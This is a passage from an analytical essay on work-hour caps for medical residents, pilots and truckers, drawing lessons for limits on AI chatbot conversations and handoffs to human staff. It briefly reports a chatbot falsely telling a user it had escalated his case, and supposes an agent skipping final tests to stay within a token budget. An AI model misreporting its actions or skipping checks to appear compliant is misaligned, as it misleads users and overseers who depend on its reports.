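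Every third or fourth shift on the old schedule lasted 24 hours or more, while no shift on the new one was longer than 16 hours. A resident typically worked one night, had about 24 hours off and then worked two or three days.

Doctors trained as observers followed the residents around the clock, for 72,102 hours in all, while nurses checked patients' charts. Two other doctors, who didn't know the site or the schedule, then classified each incident. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

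| | With shifts of 24 hours or more | With shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hours residents worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours residents slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under 4 hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| All serious errors in the unit per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

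Under the new schedule, residents slept more and did better on tests of alertness, as intended, but their raw rate of serious errors rose by 23 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between sites and between the two periods, the increase was 53 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 to 72.

Other staff made more errors too. Subtracting the residents' errors from the total leaves about 53 per 1,000 patient-days on the old schedule and 84 on the new one, although the trial was meant to change only the residents' shifts. Overloaded residents may have left more work for nurses and senior doctors. The observers also knew which schedule was running and may have recorded more errors under the new one. Landrigan and colleagues gave them standard training to limit this bias and think the bias is unlikely to explain the main result. Still, the doctors who classified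 the incidents could judge only what someone had written down.

Results varied widely between hospitals. At one site, the residents' error rate on the new schedule was 0.24 times the old rate. Two sites showed no difference. At the other three, the error rates were 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90 times the old rate.

Workload fits this pattern well. Errors rose only in the three units that started with the most patients per resident, and fell only in the unit that started with the fewest. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates*, Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who worked on both trials, says that one site had four or five patients per resident before the schedule changed and another had ten. He says that adding 25 percent to a load of ten takes residents to "a breaking point".

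This problem is called work compression. Residents in ROSTERS worked about 9.5 percent fewer hours on the new schedule. If a hospital makes that cut without hiring, it has 9.5 percent fewer residents on the unit at any moment, so each has about 10.5 percent more patients. That would raise the load from 6.7 patients per resident to 7.4. The units also had about 7 percent more patient-days under the new schedule, which would raise the load to 7.9. The rest of the rise to 8.8 probably came from how each site reorganised its rota.

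### Why adjusting for workload doesn't settle the matter

Landrigan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of shift length from the effect of workload. In one statistical model, they treated the number of patients per resident as a continuous quantity and allowed its effect on errors to follow a curve. They estimated that, at equal workload, the error rate on the new schedule was 0.54 times the old one. On that estimate, shorter shifts would nearly halve serious errors if hospitals kept workloads steady.

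The estimate changed when the researchers sorted workload into groups. It was 0.74 with four groups and 1.32 with three, and the higher figure would mean that shorter shifts caused more errors even at similar workloads.

The data were too thin for this kind of adjustment. The researchers calculated one workload figure for each site on each schedule, so they had only 12 figures, and the higher ones tended to belong to the new schedule. There were few examples of busy residents on long shifts or lightly loaded residents on short ones, so the model's estimates for those combinations relied on assumptions. If a broad workload group includes both a resident with seven patients and one with nine, the analysis may also attribute errors caused by the two extra patients to the schedule. The schedule's effect also seemed to depend on the workload, and if it did, no single figure can describe it.

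The extra patients were partly a result of the shorter shifts. Even a stable adjustment for them would show only what a hospital can expect if it shortens shifts and hires enough doctors to cover the gap. The 53 percent increase is more relevant to a hospital with no money to hire.

### What "no worse" means

ACGME relied heavily on two other trials when it decided to drop the 16-hour cap. FIRST covered 119 surgical training programmes, and iCOMPARE covered 63 in internal medicine. Both randomly assigned whole programmes to either the 2011 rules or flexible rules, which kept the 80-hour week but let programme directors schedule longer shifts and shorter breaks. The researchers in both trials concluded that flexible hours were no worse for patients on the main outcome, which was death or serious complications after surgery in FIRST and death within 30 days in iCOMPARE.

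"No worse" has a technical meaning here. In a noninferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much harm they would tolerate from the new arrangement, an amount called the noninferiority margin. They then estimate the difference between the two groups, with a confidence interval. If even the worst value in the interval is smaller than the margin, they declare the new arrangement noninferior.

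Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes Under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, set iCOMPARE's margin at one percentage point, so flexible hours would pass if the change in mortality was less than one point worse than under the cap. They measured deaths among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older Americans. Between the year before the trial and the trial year, mortality went from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in the flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in those that kept the cap. Mortality therefore fell by about 0.4 points less under flexible hours. The upper end of the confidence interval for this difference was 0.93 points, just inside the margin, so flexible hours passed.

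The trial's best estimate slightly favoured the cap, though chance could explain a difference that small. The result rules out an increase of a full point, but not of half a point.

Landrigan and Czeisler consider iCOMPARE too weak a test. In the ROSTERS paper, they and their co-authors call its statistical power suboptimal, meaning that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. *National improvements in resident physician-reported patient safety* (Weaver, Landrigan and colleagues, 2022), which both men co-wrote, questions whether the trial's margin, a rise of up to one percentage point in the death rate, is an acceptably small harm. In *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, Hopkins and Secrest (2019) calculate that a hypothetical rise of that size would mean 2,646 additional deaths, or nearly 80,000 a year if extended to the whole country.

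BMJ's *Limiting residents' working hours saves lives* (2007) summarises a study of more than 1.2 million patients before and after the 2003 rules. Over 18 months, mortality among high-risk medical patients in teaching hospitals fell by 0.25 percentage points relative to similar patients in hospitals without residents. iCOMPARE's margin was four times as large, so if the national reform caused that fall, loosening the rules could have cancelled a gain of that size and still stayed within the margin.

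Failing a noninferiority test isn't evidence of harm either. In a companion study of sleep and alertness, Basner and colleagues gave a short reaction test to 398 interns from 12 of the iCOMPARE programmes. Interns on flexible hours averaged 0.3 fewer lapses than those under the cap. But the confidence interval extended to 1.6 more lapses, past the allowed margin of one, so the researchers couldn't establish noninferiority for alertness. Silber and colleagues also couldn't establish it for readmissions within 30 days or for long hospital stays.

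### Studies before and after the rules changed

To study the 16-hour cap, Weaver and colleagues asked interns across the country to report each month their hours and whether they believed they had made a significant medical error. The researchers compared answers from 2002 to 2007, before the cap, with answers from 2014 to 2017, when it was in force. They had 78,101 monthly reports from 14,796 interns.

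Interns under the cap worked an average of 0.2 long shifts a month, compared with 4.0 before. Their working week fell from 71 hours to 62. After adjustment for factors such as age, specialty and hours of patient care, their risk of reporting at least one significant error in a month was 32 percent lower, and their risk of reporting a fatal error was 63 percent lower.

These effects are large, but there are good reasons not to credit the cap with all of them. Without adjustment, reported errors per intern fell by only 14 percent. Seven years separated the two groups, and much else in hospitals could have improved in that time. Errors that interns blamed on fatigue fell by 14 percent, while other errors fell by 15 percent. If the cap worked by making doctors less tired, errors blamed on fatigue should have fallen by clearly more than the others. Interns may have sorted their errors badly, since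 tired people are poor judges of their own impairment, but the simpler explanation is that something besides sleep was also improving.

In the same study, the researchers also compared interns within each period, which makes these results harder to explain by changes over time. Interns who worked more than 80 hours a week or did any long shifts reported more errors, and the risk rose in steps above 60 hours. However, interns in the busiest jobs may have had more chances to make mistakes.

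Studies suggest that the two reforms affected mortality differently. *Systematic review of the impact of physician work schedules on patient safety* (Weaver, Sullivan and Landrigan, 2023) combined earlier results and found that deaths were 11 percent lower after the 2003 reform, but found no significant change after the 2011 reform. The 2003 rules limited the whole working week for every resident, while the 2011 cap mainly shortened single shifts for interns, who make up only part of the workforce and work under supervision. This difference in scope may explain the different results.

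A newer meta-analysis seems to contradict this. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, gathered 108 studies and found that the odds of death within 30 days were 16 percent lower when hospitals limited shifts to 16 hours or less. But they pooled crude figures, which don't account for changes in patients or treatments. Across all shift limits, the odds of death were 11 percent lower in non-surgical specialties, but this difference disappeared when they left out studies lasting more than five years, in which medicine had more time to improve for other reasons. The two randomised trials in their mortality analysis showed no significant effect (risk ratio 1.02).

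Lark, Airhart and colleagues reviewed 24 articles in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, published in the *Journal of Graduate Medical Education* in October 2025. They found that changes in the rules had no consistent link to deaths, readmissions or length of stay. They reported reasonable agreement that working more than 80 hours a week is associated with harm, but continuing disagreement about shifts longer than 24 hours.

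ACGME commissioned that review to inform its revision of the rules, and two of the five authors also worked on FIRST. The journal didn't put it through its usual peer review. None of this makes its summary wrong, and the authors point out some of the literature's weaknesses. They found no randomised trial or multi-institution study that evaluated the 2017 rules after they took effect.

The review also covers harm to the doctors. In surveys, residents who worked long weeks and extended shifts reported more needlestick injuries, lapses of attention and car crashes. Because residents reported these events themselves, often long afterwards, the exact rates are uncertain. A hospital could still reasonably limit hours to stop doctors crashing on the way home, whether or not the limit helps patients.

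### Which explanations fit

Researchers have suggested several reasons why shorter shifts haven't reliably made patients safer. NEJM Clinician lists three possible reasons for the 2003 rules: residents still worked long shifts, hospitals didn't always follow the limits, and patients changed hands more often. Residents may also have had to fit the same work into fewer hours, and the measures of harm may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. Each explanation fits some of the results better than others.

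Poor compliance helps to explain why FIRST and iCOMPARE found so little. Both trials tested whether hospitals could be allowed more freedom over shifts, but a trial can't show the effect of long shifts if both groups work much the same hours. Interns in iCOMPARE's flexible programmes slept an average of 6.85 hours a day, about ten minutes less than the 7.03 hours in programmes with the cap. Hopkins and Secrest argue that the two groups worked the same total hours and that few programmes made much use of 28-hour shifts. In FIRST, according to Lark and colleagues, residents typically used the flexible rules only once or twice a month.

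This can't explain ROSTERS, where residents' schedules, hours and sleep all changed substantially. It also doesn't fit the interns Weaver and colleagues surveyed after 2011, who had almost stopped working long shifts.

The outcomes measured in the two flexible-hours trials were also insensitive to interns' mistakes, which helps to explain the results. Hopkins and Secrest point out that an intern's order usually passes through a senior resident, a supervising doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, any of whom may catch a mistake. Many patients who die within 30 days would have died whatever the intern did. Interns had even less influence on the result in FIRST because, according to Weaver and colleagues, they spend only about an hour a day in the operating room. Osborne and Parshuram advise readers to consider errors and near misses separately from harm and death, because a reform can reduce errors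 without visibly changing the number of deaths.

Both of Landrigan's trials counted errors directly, which should solve that problem, but they reached opposite results. Insensitive measurement might hide a benefit, but it wouldn't produce a 53 percent increase in errors.

Opponents of the 16-hour cap have stressed more frequent handoffs most as the explanation. In ROSTERS, the number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six sites, but errors rose at only three and fell by three-quarters at one. Handoffs also became more frequent in the 2004 trial, where safety improved, so more handoffs don't always make care worse. Some hospitals may have managed handoffs better, but Landrigan and colleagues compared the sites' procedures and saw no obvious pattern.

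Work compression explains more of the evidence than the other explanations do. It fits the difference between the 2004 trial, which added a doctor, and ROSTERS, which let the workload rise by about a third, as well as the differences between the ROSTERS sites. The ROSTERS researchers cite earlier evidence that safety may suffer once an intensive care doctor has more than seven patients a day, and the average load in ROSTERS went from just below seven to well above it. ACGME introduced the 2011 cap without firm workload limits or money for more staff, which may be one reason mortality didn't improve.

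The case is still circumstantial. The comparison between sites rests on six hospitals, and the researchers thought of it after seeing the results. The two trials also differed in other ways, including the age of the patients and the experience of the residents. Researchers did not assign workloads at random in either trial. To settle the matter, they would need to shorten shifts in a group of units and add doctors to only some of them.

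ACGME currently requires training programmes to pay attention to work compression, and in its guidance it tells directors to monitor residents' workloads and spread the work across the team. Its common rules for all specialties cap residents' hours but not the number of patients they see, though the committees for individual specialties may add a patient cap.

### When a cap sends work to people

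A cap on an AI assistant can overload people in the same way if every conversation that reaches the limit goes to a person. Suppose a company's chatbot has 10,000 customer conversations a day, and 5 percent of them reach a cap of 20 turns. The support team would then receive 500 more conversations a day. If the team has 50 people who each already handle 40 a day, each person's load would rise by 25 percent, to 50.

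The real increase would probably be larger, because long conversations tend to be difficult. If the chats that people took over lasted 19 percent longer than usual, as in the Alibaba experiment, the team's work would rise by about 30 percent, close to the increase in patients per resident in ROSTERS. A team with spare time might cope well, but one already at its limit might start making mistakes with everyone it helps.

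This could be worse for crisis lines and safety reviewers because users will often reach a daily limit late in the evening, after hours of use, when fewer staff may be working. If the company sends users to a charity's helpline, the charity has to find the extra staff, and the company may never learn if calls go unanswered.

The doctors in ROSTERS had more work but at least got more sleep. A chatbot needs no rest, so handing its conversation to a human is justified only if the human would do better than the model at that point or the user benefits from stopping. A tired support agent with 50 open cases may not do better than a model with a fresh context.

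Many caps don't transfer any work. Bing's limit made users start a new topic, and the limits in Adam's Law end a child's session, which adds to nobody's workload if the child then goes to bed. The warning from medicine applies to caps that are supposed to hand the user over to a human. A lower cap makes that warning more serious because more conversations reach the limit.

A company that wants such a limit can follow the 2004 trial by adding staff before the limit takes effect. It can estimate how many people it needs by checking its logs for how many conversations would have reached the cap in a typical week, and at what hours. It can also limit how many cases each person has open. When everyone has reached that limit, the software could restart the model for routine requests and reserve the remaining staff time for users who show signs of danger, though it would need a risk-based trigger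 to find them.

Companies will also want to loosen their caps, as Microsoft did with Bing, and to show that users came to no harm. They should choose a margin that suits the harm. If one long conversation in 1,000 leads to serious harm, a company using a margin of one percentage point, like iCOMPARE's, could call the new limit noninferior even if the rate rose from 0.1 percent to almost 1.1 percent, about 11 times as high.

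The choice of whom to study matters as much. In ROSTERS, errors rose across the whole unit, including errors by staff whose shifts the trial wasn't meant to change. If a chatbot cap overloads a support team, it will also harm some customers who phoned the team directly and never used the chatbot. To detect that harm, the company would have to introduce the cap at only some support centres, then compare errors in all the cases each centre handled.

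## How aviation and trucking combine fixed limits with risk management

The 16-hour cap on American interns' shifts was the same whether a shift began at seven in the morning or at midnight. Airline pilots' limits change with the hour they start work and the number of flights they make. An airline can schedule longer duties only if it convinces the regulator that it has another way of keeping its pilots alert. This makes aviation a useful model for combining caps with risk-based triggers. Trucking is more of a warning, because it shows how people can respond when they can no longer easily evade a limit.

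### The American rules for pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its current rules for passenger flights in 2012 as Part 117 of the aviation regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements*, 2022). The main limit applies to the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot has to report for work until the crew parks the aircraft after the last flight, including any waiting between flights.

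These are some of the limits, in hours, for a crew with no relief pilot, from eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* in the government's online edition of the regulations:

| Duty starts | One flight | Four flights | Seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A pilot who is used to local time and has one flight can be on duty for 14 hours if the duty starts at 08:00, but only 10 hours if it starts at 23:30. The night limit is shorter because the duty runs through the early morning, when the body clock makes people sleepiest. Separate limits on flying time allow 9 hours for the 08:00 start and 8 hours for the 23:30 start.

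A pilot who hasn't adjusted to the local time zone loses another half hour of duty. Extra pilots raise the limit because the crew can take turns sleeping. With four pilots and a proper bunk, a crew that starts in the morning can be on duty for 19 hours.

Pilots must have at least 10 hours off before each duty period, including a chance to sleep for 8 hours without interruption. They also need 30 hours off in a row every week and can't exceed 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days. A pilot who worked four 14-hour days would have four hours left. Flying for another airline counts towards the 60 hours.

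If unexpected weather or a mechanical fault delays take-off, the captain and the airline can extend the duty by up to two hours. The first pilot could then work until midnight and the second until 11:30. But a pilot can have only one extension of more than 30 minutes before the next 30-hour break, and it can't take them past the weekly limit. The airline must report such an extension to the FAA within 10 days. If the cause was within the airline's control, the airline must also explain how it will prevent a repeat, and make the change within 30 days. Once the plane is in the air, the crew can exceed the limit for as long as it takes to land safely.

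Pilots must also declare that they are fit for duty before they fly. A pilot who arrives too tired to fly safely must refuse the work, even with hours left under the limit, and an airline can't let pilots continue after they report being too tired.

Pilots can therefore end a duty early if they feel exhausted, but they generally can't extend a 14-hour limit to 15 just because they feel fine. This fits the sleep research, in which people who felt alert often performed badly.

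### How an airline earns an exception

An airline that wants to schedule duties beyond these limits needs a fatigue risk management system (FRMS). According to eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system*, the airline must get FAA approval for the system, which must protect against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the ordinary rules do. It must include a written policy, training, fatigue reports from crews, fatigue monitoring, an incident reporting process, and a performance evaluation.

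NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes fixed limits as a single line of defence that does not account for differences between operations or between crew members. A fatigue risk management system (FRMS) is supposed to add defences based on evidence from the airline's own flights.

International guidance explains how this works. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, wrote some of it with the airlines' trade association and the pilots' federation, in IATA, ICAO and IFALPA's *Fatigue Management Guide for Airline Operators* (2015). Suppose an airline wants an 11-hour duty for the pilot who starts at 23:30, one hour over the American limit. Under the guidance, the process would go roughly like this:

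1. The airline collects data on the hours its crews plan and actually work, their fatigue reports, and how sleepy they feel during flights. Some pilots may wear motion sensors that estimate when they sleep, although the sensors can't distinguish sleep from lying still.
2. It may put the proposed schedule through a fatigue model, a computer program that predicts how tired an average person would be. This step is optional.
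3. It proposes a maximum duty, precautions such as a planned nap, and a threshold for acceptable fatigue. The threshold might be the share of pilots who report being very sleepy shortly before landing. The regulator has to agree to the limits and the measures.
4. It runs a trial while monitoring crews closely, and the regulator reviews the results before approving the system.
5. After approval, both keep checking the figures. If fatigue rises above the threshold, the airline may have to change its precautions, and the regulator can require a shorter duty.

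An FRMS is therefore a supervised exception to fixed limits. The airline still has a maximum for each operation, and the regulator still judges its safety against the ordinary limits. An airline can use an FRMS for a few difficult routes and keep the ordinary limits everywhere else, which is often cheaper.

ICAO's *Manual for the Oversight of Fatigue Management Approaches* advises countries to have sound fixed limits and inspectors who can oversee them before allowing any airline to use an FRMS. Inspectors then need to learn to judge data, risk assessments and fatigue models instead of only checking hours. ICAO warns that an FRMS could make flying less safe if the regulator lacks the resources to supervise it.

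The models need checking too. *Safety Performance Metrics and Benchmark* (Aeschbach, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared a widely used Boeing model with crews' own ratings. In 148 duties that started between 06:00 and 13:29, the two agreed well when the duty lasted 11 hours or more, but the model slightly overestimated the chance of high fatigue on shorter duties. It did the same on shorter duties for crews whose body clocks were between time zones, though that comparison covered only 21 duties. The researchers gave the model recorded sleep data for nearly everyone. Airlines usually have the model predict sleep as well, so airlines' results are likely to be less accurate.

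### What the European studies found

When the European Union adopted its current limits in 2014, it told its aviation regulator, EASA, to keep reviewing whether they worked. Researchers have since studied crews in two phases, the first of which covered 24 airlines, according to TravelDailyNews. As the plane began its descent on the last flight of a duty period, pilots and cabin crew rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9, where 7 means sleepy but not struggling to stay awake and 9 means fighting sleep. The researchers counted 7 or more as high fatigue.

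Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Merge of the Results of the Current and Previous Contract*, brought the two phases together:

| Type of duty | Share of ratings showing high fatigue |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 16% |
| Late finish | 31% |
| Night | 32% |
| Night, over 10 hours | 42% |
| Started between 06:00 and 13:29, over 13 hours | 40% |

The last row matters for the American rules, which allow the pilot who starts at 08:00 to work for 14 hours. A duty can therefore start at a good time of day, stay within the limit and still leave a substantial share of crews very tired. The worst results came from overnight duties of more than 11 hours by crews whose body clocks were between time zones. Close to 70 percent of the ratings from those duties showed high fatigue, but there were very few such ratings.

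The first phase also showed that a threshold in European guidance was badly placed. The guidance had stressed fatigue management for night duties of more than 10 hours, but not for shorter ones. Flight Safety Foundation reports that crews were more likely to be very tired on both, with no significant difference between them. The figures in the table are raw shares, so the gap between 32 and 42 percent doesn't contradict this. EASA's *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation (FTL) Report* concluded that fixed limits alone weren't enough to prevent high fatigue at night. EASA's *Flight and duty time limitations and rest requirements for commercial air transport* (2023) added the study's recommendations on night and late duties to the rules, and fatigue management now applies to all such duties.

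After the second phase, Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen judged the basic approach "sound" because both long duties and extra flights made high fatigue more likely (*Effectiveness of the Current Flight and Duty Time Limitations*, 2025). Start times mattered for night and other disruptive duties, but much less for duties that began between 06:00 and 13:29. NLR's *Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members* goes further, calling the limits "largely effective".

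That verdict is too favorable, because every type of duty the researchers investigated came out worse than ordinary daytime duties. Roelen and colleagues also suggest that tighter limits could be ineffective because so many causes of fatigue interact, but the study didn't test tighter limits. NLR reports that duty length was the strongest predictor of fatigue, which is a reason to expect shorter duties to help.

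A pilot on standby at home may be called in late in the day, so European rules cap the time awake across standby and flying at 18 hours. High fatigue was uncommon on these duties, so the limit may be working. But fatigue was more closely related to how much pilots had slept than to how long they had been awake, so the limit may be based on the wrong measure. A pilot who had slept for four hours could be dangerously tired well before the eighteenth hour.

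These studies don't measure how much the limits themselves reduce fatigue, because they had no comparison group of crews working without them. The evidence also relies on crews' ratings of their own fatigue. The researchers gave them reaction tests as well, but the results barely changed with the length or timing of the duty, perhaps because nobody supervised the tests. Still, the ratings do seem to indicate real risk. Sallinen and colleagues cite driving research in which almost half of the people who rated themselves 7, and nearly all of those who chose 8 or 9, were at significantly higher risk of an accident or erratic driving within minutes.

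The second phase also shows how an exception can become routine. European pilots may take a short nap in the cockpit, called controlled rest, if they become unexpectedly tired and the workload allows it. In the study, 38 percent of pilots had taken one. In almost 30 percent of cases, they napped to prevent tiredness they expected, and a quarter of the reported naps exceeded the recommended 30 minutes. Napping probably made those flights safer, but a schedule that works only because pilots use an emergency measure is a bad schedule.

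### IndiGo's missing pilots

In December 2025, new limits on pilots' hours contributed to a breakdown in operations at IndiGo, an Indian budget airline. India's regulator had introduced the limits in two stages, on 1 July and 1 November, after court directions. According to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA’s FDTL Rules*, the second stage allowed pilots at most two night landings per roster period and two night duties in a row.

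IndiGo needed more pilots to run the same flights under these rules, especially at night, and it had underestimated how many. NDTV's *IndiGo to Cancel More Flights for 2-3 Days* reports that cancellations had been rising since late November. They reached 170 to 200 a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiGo flight disruptions DGCA reviews request for FDTL exemptions*. Connor's *IndiGo cancellations snarl India's air travel for fourth day* (2025) reports that on 5 December, the fourth day of severe disruption, IndiGo cancelled about 1,000 flights, including all its departures from Delhi.

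The regulator then exempted IndiGo from some of the new requirements until 10 February 2026. It promised to review the airline's progress, including its hiring, every 15 days, according to Rediff's *DGCA Exempts IndiGo Amid Flight Disruptions*. IndiGo had 30 days to submit a plan for full compliance, according to Asianet Newsable's *DGCA grants IndiGo temporary exemption from crew duty rules till 2026* (2025). The regulator also withdrew an instruction that had stopped airlines from counting pilots' leave as their weekly rest. Nagpal's *IndiGo flight cancellations* (2025) reports that several airlines had asked for relief.

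The duty limits don't fully explain the crisis. The regulator also blamed poor crew planning and winter conditions, and Flightradar24's *Why IndiGo are cancelling flights* reports that IndiGo admitted to misjudgement and gaps in its planning. Pilots and other aviation experts quoted in The Core's *IndiGo's crisis forces govt rule rollback but it is not over yet* say the airline had almost two years to prepare but didn't hire enough people.

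An employer with no spare staff must either cut service or break a new duty cap. Hospitals could hide a similar shortage by giving each doctor more patients. IndiGo couldn't assign one crew to two planes at once, so its shortage became obvious within weeks. The regulator let service fail before relaxing the cap.

Under the American rules, an airline using an FRMS has to show that its alternative is at least as safe before it can exceed the limits. India's regulator, by contrast, granted IndiGo's exemption to stabilise the airline's operations. It insisted that the exemption didn't dilute safety, but the reviews it described focused on whether IndiGo was hiring enough crew. Stranded passengers needed a quick decision, so it would have been better to agree in advance on which flights to cancel first and which rules could never be relaxed.

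IndiGo misjudged its staffing needs despite advance notice and a phased start. A company could make the same mistake when estimating how many staff a chatbot cap will require, so it should try the cap on a small share of users first.

### Truckers and the electronic log

American truck drivers had hour limits for decades before officials could easily check them. Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that federal rules date from 1937 and that drivers, employers and customers have evaded them ever since when money was at stake. From December 2017, most long-distance drivers needed an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The devices left the limits unchanged but made violations much harder to hide. The US Department of Transportation had estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions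 Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested that prediction in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. They used records of millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The records cover the period before the mandate, a few months of light enforcement, and the first six months of strict enforcement, which began in April 2018.

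Truck drivers followed the hour limits more closely after electronic logging devices (ELDs) became mandatory. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MH&L News, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the mandate began and by more than 50 percent under strict enforcement.

Crashes did not clearly fall. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that they rose by 11.6 percent among independent drivers who own their trucks and by 9 percent among companies with 2 to 20 trucks. More freight on the roads or other changes in those months could account for some of the increase. FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* says more cautiously that small operators had no decrease in accidents, while their unsafe driving increased compared with that of large companies.

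Speeding is the most likely explanation. Many drivers earn more by covering more miles, so a driver who can no longer work an extra hour may try to cover the same distance in less time. In the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop says that drivers seem to have compressed their routes into the hours available, and that this probably caused more accidents. Unsafe driving rose most among small and medium-sized companies that hadn't used the devices before, which strengthens the case that the mandate was responsible.

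Still, the study tested only whether stricter enforcement of limits on driving hours made roads safer within a few months. The limits themselves stayed the same, so the results don't show whether having them is a good idea. Drivers and their customers may also have needed longer to adjust, for instance by agreeing on more realistic delivery times. But a later FreightWaves investigation, *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, reports that the US government couldn't confirm that the mandate had improved safety.

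An AI cap could have similar side effects. If a company limits turns, users may pack more into each message. An agent with a fixed token budget might skip its final tests to stay within it. The company would miss both problems if it checked only whether conversations stayed within the cap, just as the logs recorded excellent compliance while drivers were speeding. It would also need to measure harmful replies and failed tasks.

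### What an AI rule could borrow

A cap can vary with circumstances. The FAA's table accounts for the time of day and the number of flights, yet an airline can apply it without judging how any particular pilot feels. A companion chatbot could likewise allow, for example, two hours in the afternoon but only 30 minutes after midnight, in the user's local time. For an agent working alone, the limit could instead depend on the task, and be lower for work that involves deleting files or making payments.

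The FAA's extensions would also work well for AI assistants. If a company gives users in crisis more time, it could allow only one extra half hour and would have to record and review the reason. Users would then gain little by mentioning suicide just to keep chatting. Agents need something like the rule for planes already in the air. An agent that reaches its limit halfway through updating a database should be able to finish or undo the update, but not start another task.

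Airlines combine hour limits with pilots' declarations about their fitness to fly. An AI company could similarly combine a cap on conversation length with a trigger that could stop a conversation earlier if there were signs of danger. A low risk score would not extend the conversation past the cap.

To remove the cap altogether, the company would have to run a trial, show an outside body that its trigger protects users at least as well as the cap, and keep reporting the results, as an airline does for an FRMS. ICAO's manual calls for extra monitoring when an airline opens a new route, and a new version of a model would need the same. AI companies replace their models often, and approval of one version would be weak evidence that the trigger works for the next.

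A baseline is hard to find for AI assistants. Aviation regulators set their limits using decades of sleep research, and airlines can compare a fatigue risk management system with those limits. The evidence on long AI conversations doesn't yet support a particular limit in minutes or turns. Even if a company proved that its trigger was as safe as a one-hour cap, no one would know whether the cap was safe.

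Other parts of the pilot rules don't apply to AI models at all. Rest periods do nothing for a model, and its own report that it is fit to continue would be weak evidence, particularly if its context has already distorted its replies.

Pilots are also licensed, and the hours they fly for any airline count toward their weekly limit, whereas even Adam's Law leaves out the time a child spends on another company's chatbot.

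## What goes wrong when one party hands work to another

An airline changes crews between flights, and a crew that reaches its limit in the air can still land the plane. Hospital patients are still ill when a shift ends, so a limit on doctors' hours forces someone else to take over partway through treatment. Similarly, if an AI assistant stops at a cap or because a trigger fires while the user still needs help, either a person takes over or the user goes without help. A fair comparison of caps and triggers has to count both the harm from handoffs and the harm to users who never reach anyone.

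### How handoffs fail

According to Starmer (2014), communication failures contribute to two-thirds of the most serious incidents reported to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The simplest mistake is to leave out a fact. Suppose a day doctor hands over a man with pneumonia and doesn't mention that he once reacted badly to an antibiotic. The night doctor may prescribe it.

The reasons for a decision are even easier to lose. The day doctor may have held back fluids because the man has a weak heart. If the note records only that he has had no fluids, the night doctor may assume that someone forgot them and then order some.

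Even when a handoff note is complete, a task can end up with nobody responsible for it. For example, both doctors may know that a blood result is due at nine, but each may expect the other to check it.

The night doctor may also trust the summary too much, a mistake psychologists call anchoring. If the note lists pneumonia, the doctor may attribute new chest pain to it and miss a blood clot in the lung. But a handoff can also help, because a newcomer sometimes catches a mistake that the first doctor had stopped questioning.

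All of this can happen when a chatbot hands a conversation over to a person. The important fact may be 200 messages back, and the chatbot's explanation of its earlier advice may be wrong. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his case, which is an extreme example of unclear responsibility because no one at OpenAI knew he was waiting. Anchoring is also a risk, since a counsellor who reads "user is anxious about exams" may take longer to ask about suicide.

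### Doctors who take over other doctors' patients

*Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?* (Petersen, Brennan and colleagues, 1994) studied all 3,146 patients admitted to the medical service of a city teaching hospital over four months. Doctors reported complications confidentially. A panel of three specialists confirmed 124 and judged 54 of them potentially preventable. The researchers compared the patients who had these 54 complications with matched patients.

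A doctor from another team was covering in 26 percent of the preventable complications, against 12 percent of the comparison cases. Adjusted for other risk factors, including how ill the patients were, the odds of a preventable complication were about six times as high under a covering doctor. But only about 14 of the complications happened under covering doctors, so the estimate is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 26.7). Covering doctors also tend to work nights and weekends, when hospitals have fewer staff, which could account for some of the harm. A later study at three sites found no relationship between changes of resident and harm to patients, according to PSNet's *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events* (2016).

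Residents also move to a new ward every few weeks and hand over all their patients for good. In *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016) studied 230,701 patients at ten American veterans' hospitals. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *End-of-rotation resident handoffs associated with slightly higher patient mortality*, the odds of dying in hospital were 12 percent higher for patients whose intern changed, and 18 percent higher for those whose intern and senior resident both changed. When only the senior resident changed, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

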